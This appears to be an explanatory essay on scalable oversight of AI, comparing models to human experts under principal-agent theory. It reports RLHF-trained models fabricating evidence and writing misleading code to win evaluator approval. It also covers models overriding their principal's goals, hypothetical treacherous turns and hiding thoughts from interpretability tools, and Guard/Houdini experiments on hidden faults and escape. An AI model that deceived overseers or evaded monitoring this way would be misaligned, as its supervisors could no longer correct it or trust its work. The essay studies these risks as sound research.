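In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training rewards the first model for outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train a small model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. They also trained a small model to write programs, but had too few human ratings for it. Instead, they rewarded the model for programs that passed two very simple tests, which was close to how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

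Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to check each answer against the story and ten minutes to check each program, which they could run on their own test cases. The training raised their approval of the answers by 6 or 9 percentage points, depending on the ratings used, and of the programs by 14, but barely made the models more accurate. The evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before one version of the training and 65% after it. For faulty programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

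The trained models had become better at defending their mistakes. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem rather than the extra training itself.

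These evaluators were experienced readers and Python programmers who had too little time, so they resembled a busy expert principal more than a lay one. Wen and colleagues did not test people without those skills. But the result shows that supervisors who understand the subject can still train a model to fool them.

### A buyer, a website and a simulated user

Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent mistakes before the model started work. In their 2026 experiment on website buyers, a model divided the project into small decisions and asked the user about each one. The user only had to choose or rank options, or reply "don't know" or "don't care". The model used the answers to decide what to ask next, then wrote a document that set out what the website should do.

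DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played most of the users, acting as a buyer without software expertise. Another model did most of the expert evaluation by checking the document against a list of requirements. GPT-5's document met 67% of the requirements, up from 50% after an ordinary open-ended conversation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 36% to 55%, which is the paper's headline 54% relative improvement. However, Gemini met 46% of the requirements without any conversation with the user, and the relative improvement over that was about 19%.

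The simulation may overstate how well the method works, because the simulated buyer answered from a full description of the desired site, while a real buyer may not have worked out what they want. In a separate test, DeepSeek-R1 matched human annotators' answers about 68% of the time on questions where the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers also hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but one person is too few to tell how much buyers in general would gain.

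### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) worked out how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgments.

Suppose a model chooses among K possible diagnoses and is right in a share A of cases. For each case, the researchers pick one of the diagnoses at random and ask a specialist in that disease whether it is the right one. Usually the specialist says no. If the model's diagnosis is correct, it cannot be the one the specialist has ruled out. If it is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong diagnoses, so there is a 1/(K − 1) chance that it is the one ruled out. Let q be the share of these cases in which the model avoided the ruled-out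 diagnosis. Then

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible diagnoses and q at 90%, the model's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A "no" carries less information than a correct diagnosis, so the researchers need more of them, nearly four times as many in this example, to get an equally precise estimate.

The method has not yet been tested with real specialists. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from answer keys, so the replies were never wrong or uncertain. On medical abstracts sorted by disease, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% estimated from ordinary labels. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, it estimated 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels. The method also assumes that for every possible answer, someone can reliably accept or reject it, so a manager who could ask every specialist would learn the right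 answer. It makes knowledge scattered among many people easier to use, but it does not help when nobody has the knowledge needed.

### Do AI companies use these methods?

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in October 2026 that no frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models) had been documented using such protocols in production. Labs may use some of them without saying so publicly. Bodkin and his co-authors also expect the amount of AI-written code to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to understand, a problem that none of the experiments covered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

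## Where does the comparison between human experts and AI models hold, and where does it fail?

Wentworth compared a model to a lawyer, but clients can protect themselves by suing a lawyer, reporting them to a professional body or threatening their career. The people in these experiments had none of these protections, but they could wipe the model's memory and start again.

### What takes the place of the licence and the lawsuit?

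A licence shows that a lawyer has passed an exam and that a professional body can punish bad work. Developers also test models before releasing them, but a good score is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Someone who passes a hard law exam can almost certainly add up a bill, but a model's abilities may be much less even. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study, for instance, learned to trust their assistant on facts but not on arithmetic.

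Liability made the largest difference in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market. Professionals take it seriously because they have money and a career to lose, and a model has neither. A court can still make the developer pay, which gives the developer a reason to train the model better. But the developer may know no more than the customer about whether a particular contract is sound.

A popular model builds a track record faster than any lawyer could, because it serves so many people. But the record only helps where someone can see how the work turned out, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone invokes a contract it worked on. A model that misunderstands a clause may also get it wrong for everyone who asks, rather than for the few dozen clients a lawyer with the same misunderstanding would affect.

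Of the restraints Sharma described, review by colleagues is the hardest to replace. Every lawyer has peers who can read the same draft. Human experts can review a model's work only as long as they know enough to judge it. After that, the only available reviewers are other models, which may have learned the same mistakes from the same text.

### What can only a model's supervisor do?

Contradictions are easier to find in a model's answers than in a lawyer's, because the supervisor can clear the conversation and ask the same question again. A lawyer will remember the first answer and try to be consistent with it.

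How much it helps to ask a model the same question repeatedly depends on why the model makes mistakes. If it gets each question right 80% of the time and its mistakes are random, a supervisor who asks five times and takes the majority answer will be right about 94% of the time. But if the model has learned something false about one question in five, its five answers to each question will agree, and the supervisor will still be right only 80% of the time. Goldman's warning about experts who repeat one another applies fully to copies of a single model.

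Supervisors can also have two copies of a model argue against each other, and debate helped people who depended entirely on their advisers. The copies start out evenly matched, whereas one of two human lawyers may be the better speaker. Even between copies, the truth may be harder to argue for than the falsehood.

Retraining is more powerful and more dangerous than any tool an employer has. An employer who praises flattering advice may get more of it from one lawyer, but a developer who rewards it changes the model itself. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for human approval made its mistakes more convincing. Retraining therefore makes oversight easier only if the supervisors' verdicts are mostly right, which non-experts can't guarantee.

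Researchers can also record everything that happens inside a model, though they can interpret little of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in comments on a draft of Cotra's post that GPT-3 clearly contained a great deal of medical knowledge, but that nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. He was more hopeful about finding that knowledge than about training the model from outside with better feedback.

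### Does principal-agent theory cover agents this capable?

Economists have long studied agents who know more than their principals, so their models might show what happens as AI systems become more capable. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) used these models to criticise a scenario by Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that AI systems would become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, while people gradually lost control of where society was heading.

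Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents, which are what agents earn beyond the price of their services because the principal can't see everything they know and do. He listed many things that make agents harder to control, such as hidden actions, noisy results, a lack of similar agents to choose from, and easy coordination among agents, but he did not include intelligence. He pointed out that economists usually assume agents are perfectly rational, and their models still typically produce modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones. Two years later, Cotra described an eight-year-old heir with much the same problem, but was more pessimistic about the child's prospects.

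Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in 2020 and consulted several economists. They found that principal-agent models hardly ever cover a principal who is less rational than the agent. The agent may be perfectly rational, but the principal usually is too. After an extensive search, they found only two papers that covered this case.

Principal-agent models also typically assume that the principal knows what the agent could do, even if she doesn't know what it did. For example, a driver knows that a mechanic might overcharge. Carlier and Davidson contrasted this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. It invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An economist could write a model in which the principal has not thought of this possibility,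 but the disaster would follow from that assumption, and the model would not help estimate how likely such an oversight is.

Hanson replied that real principals often fail to foresee what their agents might do. He argued that economists would have good reason to study this if it mattered much, and that simple models can be useful even when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions. This is a fair point about human agents, but it doesn't support his stronger argument, because a model with two perfectly rational parties cannot show what happens when one falls far behind the other.

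Carlier and Davidson still thought principal-agent theory could help predict how much AI agents would gain at their principals' expense. These gains, called rents, should rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. Competition should reduce them, and could be fierce between agents that anyone can copy. Carlier and Davidson also thought Hanson had misread Christiano, whose scenario needs only ordinary rents. AI systems could slowly accumulate wealth and influence from these rents, and principal-agent models do not cover what an agent does with its earnings.

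Another assumption is that courts will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, objected that powerful AI systems might escape punishment. Carlier and Davidson agreed that this could happen if AI advanced very quickly, but expected people to stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement. One reader suggested that the real contract with an AI system is the set of motives its developers give it, which needs no court. That would be a great advantage over hiring a lawyer if developers could choose those motives precisely and check the result.

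*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the observation that contracts between people almost never specify what to do in every situation, and that a model's instructions or reward have the same gaps. A lawyer can fill many of these gaps by knowing what clients normally want. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory to models that secretly pursue their own goals, and argues that economists had already defined several problems that AI researchers have recently given new names.

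A commenter on Hanson's post described a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as agents in a simple online shopping task. Both overrode their principal's objectives, and GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to what it had learned in training, regardless of what the principal could see. This suggests another difference from the lawyer. A lawyer in private practice works for the client, but a developer has already shaped the model before the client gives it any instructions.

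### What if a model behaves well only while someone is checking?

Cotra raised the objection to her own proposal that a model might understand it is in training, behave helpfully until people can no longer correct it, and then do harm. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn, and the schemer in her hiring analogy behaves the same way.

She accepted that her projects were not designed to find such a model and said she was very unsure how much they would help. But she did not think any other line of research was both practical and aimed directly at the problem. She also expected small, clumsy deceptions to appear before dangerous ones, which would give researchers something to study. She thought a significant share of the risk from AI came from more ordinary failures, which sandwiching could address.

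Her second point matters most because the argument depends on early deceptions being clumsy enough for someone to notice. Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, another researcher at his institute, discussed in their comments whether looking inside the model would help. Yudkowsky thought it might at least give some warning, but he expected the warnings to stop once a model could hide its thoughts from the tools without revealing its intention to do so. He also feared that competing developers would ignore the warnings they did get.

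Hubinger agreed that the tools would fail against a model that is actively trying to fool them. He wanted to use them earlier, to understand what happens during training and avoid producing such a model. Rohin Shah added that if supervisors can see how a model reasons, they can reward right answers reached for the right reasons. Cotra worried that this would train models to look good when inspected with the tools. Hubinger thought the risk was manageable because the training process itself is not intelligent enough to trick a good overseer. Yudkowsky replied that the approach was doomed.

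The disagreement is about whether researchers can understand a model before it becomes good at hiding things. Comparisons with human institutions can't settle this, because clients have never been able to inspect a lawyer's thoughts or change how those thoughts develop.

Cotra later argued in another post that a naive approach to training powerful models could well end in an AI takeover. When a reader asked whether she had given up on sandwiching, she replied that she was still fairly optimistic about it. The new post had deliberately assumed simple safety measures. She thought carefully built versions of debate and similar methods could make a significant difference, and sandwiching was a way to test them.

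### Does a method that works below expert level keep working above it?

Researchers can test a method only while some experts still know more than the model, so at some point they have to extrapolate.

Cotra argued that supervising a model slightly better than the best humans need not be a large leap from supervising one slightly worse. Suppose a set of tools lets novices supervise a model as well as experts do, without containing any of the experts' own knowledge, and suppose similar tools work in many fields and for people at many levels of ability. She saw no particular reason why such tools should then fail once a model passes the best humans. Passing the best human stock-picker, for example, would be notable to people but would not obviously affect the tools.

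She proposed three ways to test this without better experts:

- Give ordinary people and top hedge fund analysts the same assistance, and have each group train a stock-picking model. If the assistance works, it should no longer matter who received it, and the two models should behave alike.
- Compare a model trained on the analysts' judgments with one trained on what share prices actually did over the following year.
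- Develop tools that let professional Go players learn new ideas from the inside of AlphaGo Zero, then use similar tools to check whether a stock-picking model is doing its best.

Agreement in the first test would be encouraging, but both groups could have been fooled in the same way. Hindsight is a better check when results arrive soon enough. Cotra did not want to depend on it permanently, because a sufficiently capable system could interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to see the results.

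Yudkowsky thought such experiments were worth doing but wanted researchers to state which other conditions might have to stay the same for a method to keep working. A method might work only while the model cannot predict human psychology in detail. It might fail when developers optimise much harder, or when the model's own actions have changed the world it was trained on. He also saw value in testing a method on people who are easy to fool while people who are harder to fool check the result, but only if researchers do not try too many times. A team that keeps adjusting its method until the experts approve may end up with one that fools the experts too. Bowman and colleagues' outer loop carries this risk because it repeats the experiment with a new method after each failure.

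Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used language models on both sides. A weaker model, the Guard, tries to control or catch a stronger one, the Houdini. Each receives an Elo rating for the game, as chess players do, and the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>)

where d is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A difference of 100 points reduces it to 36%, and a difference of 400 to 9%.

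Which side gained more from general ability depended on the task. In debates, it helped judges but gave debaters almost no advantage. In a game where one player (the Houdini) hid a fault in a computer program and another (the Guard) looked for it, general ability helped the Houdini more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote faults that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

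Engels and colleagues then studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A chain succeeds only if every step does. Adding intermediate supervisors helps when checking is easier than cheating, and makes things worse when it isn't. If the overseer (the Guard) and the model it oversees (the Houdini) are evenly matched at equal ability and gain equally from more of it, splitting a 400-point gap into four steps reduces the chance of success from 9% to less than 2%. But if the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, and the Houdini is 800 points more capable overall, one step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25% and four steps 33%.

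With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates for a 400-point gap in general ability were 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0% for the hidden fault, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin.

These results partly support Cotra. Oversight became less reliable as the gap grew, but the fitted curves show no sudden collapse when a model is only slightly ahead. The results also show why successful oversight of models just above expert level would not justify confidence in overseeing models far above it. However, no humans served as Guards, and the Houdinis cheated because the researchers told them to, so the percentages can't be applied directly to lay people supervising a real model.

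### Do suitable experts still exist in 2026?

In 2021, Cotra could assume that experts in most fields knew more than the best model, but that assumption is no longer safe for well-defined problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A leading specialist would need about a day or less for a typical one, and no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, for less than $3 per problem on average.

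Models improved while the physicists were still assembling the test. At a colloquium in September, leading models could solve about 60% of the problems, according to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Some of the answers that the researchers first marked wrong turned out to be right. The model had found hidden errors in several of the human solutions, as the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported in *Mathematics Has Fallen to AI. How Long Can Physics Hold Out?*

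Answer keys had already caused problems in older physics tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit 152 cases, drawn from three tests, in which a model appeared to have failed every attempt. The model was at fault in four. Many of the other failures came from marking software, which in one case gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. But experts make mistakes too. In a set of 50 problems written by condensed matter specialists, the auditors repaired 29 and discarded one.

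Experts could still act as judges in these cases. Physicists could recognise an error once somebody pointed it out, and the auditors could decide who was right. But they could no longer reliably write down the correct answer beforehand and mark the model against it. An expert who reconsiders after reading the model's objection is a better judge if the objection is sound, but is also open to persuasion, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were.

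Researchers can still use such problems in sandwiching experiments with weaker models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 54% of Chandra and colleagues' set. Researchers can also choose less well-defined work. Physicists still have to decide which questions to ask and how to turn them into calculations, and *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that models lose track of earlier results during a project and often struggle to find a worthwhile next step.

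The near-perfect score on the 50 calculations is weak evidence of how well models do this kind of work. Chandra and colleagues included no important open problems, because they advised contributors to publish such results directly. Their problems mostly require adapting a known technique to a new case, an exercise that supervisors often give to new graduate students. They conclude that research still needs human experts, though they think models might excel at it on their own in the near future. So for now, experts can still serve as the upper reference for less well-defined work, which is closer to the fuzzy tasks Cotra wanted to study.

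### When a computer can check the work

Some problems no longer need an expert judge. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Huxiu reports that a computer checked the lines one by one.

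People can trust the result without understanding all 17 million lines of the proof if they trust the checker and confirm that the theorem it checked is the Riemann hypothesis, which takes far less reading. This is the best example to support the reply to Wentworth that some work is hard to do but easy to check. Such checking already helps lay principals, since Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal training in mathematics prompted some of the AI agents that solved open problems.

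Few managers could use a program to check whether an expert's work meets their needs, because they would first have to state those needs exactly. A program can confirm that a business owner's contract defines all its terms and that the payments add up, but whether the contract protects the owner depends on what the supplier does, how a court reads the wording and which risks the owner is willing to take. An owner who could state all of that formally would already have done much of the lawyer's job.
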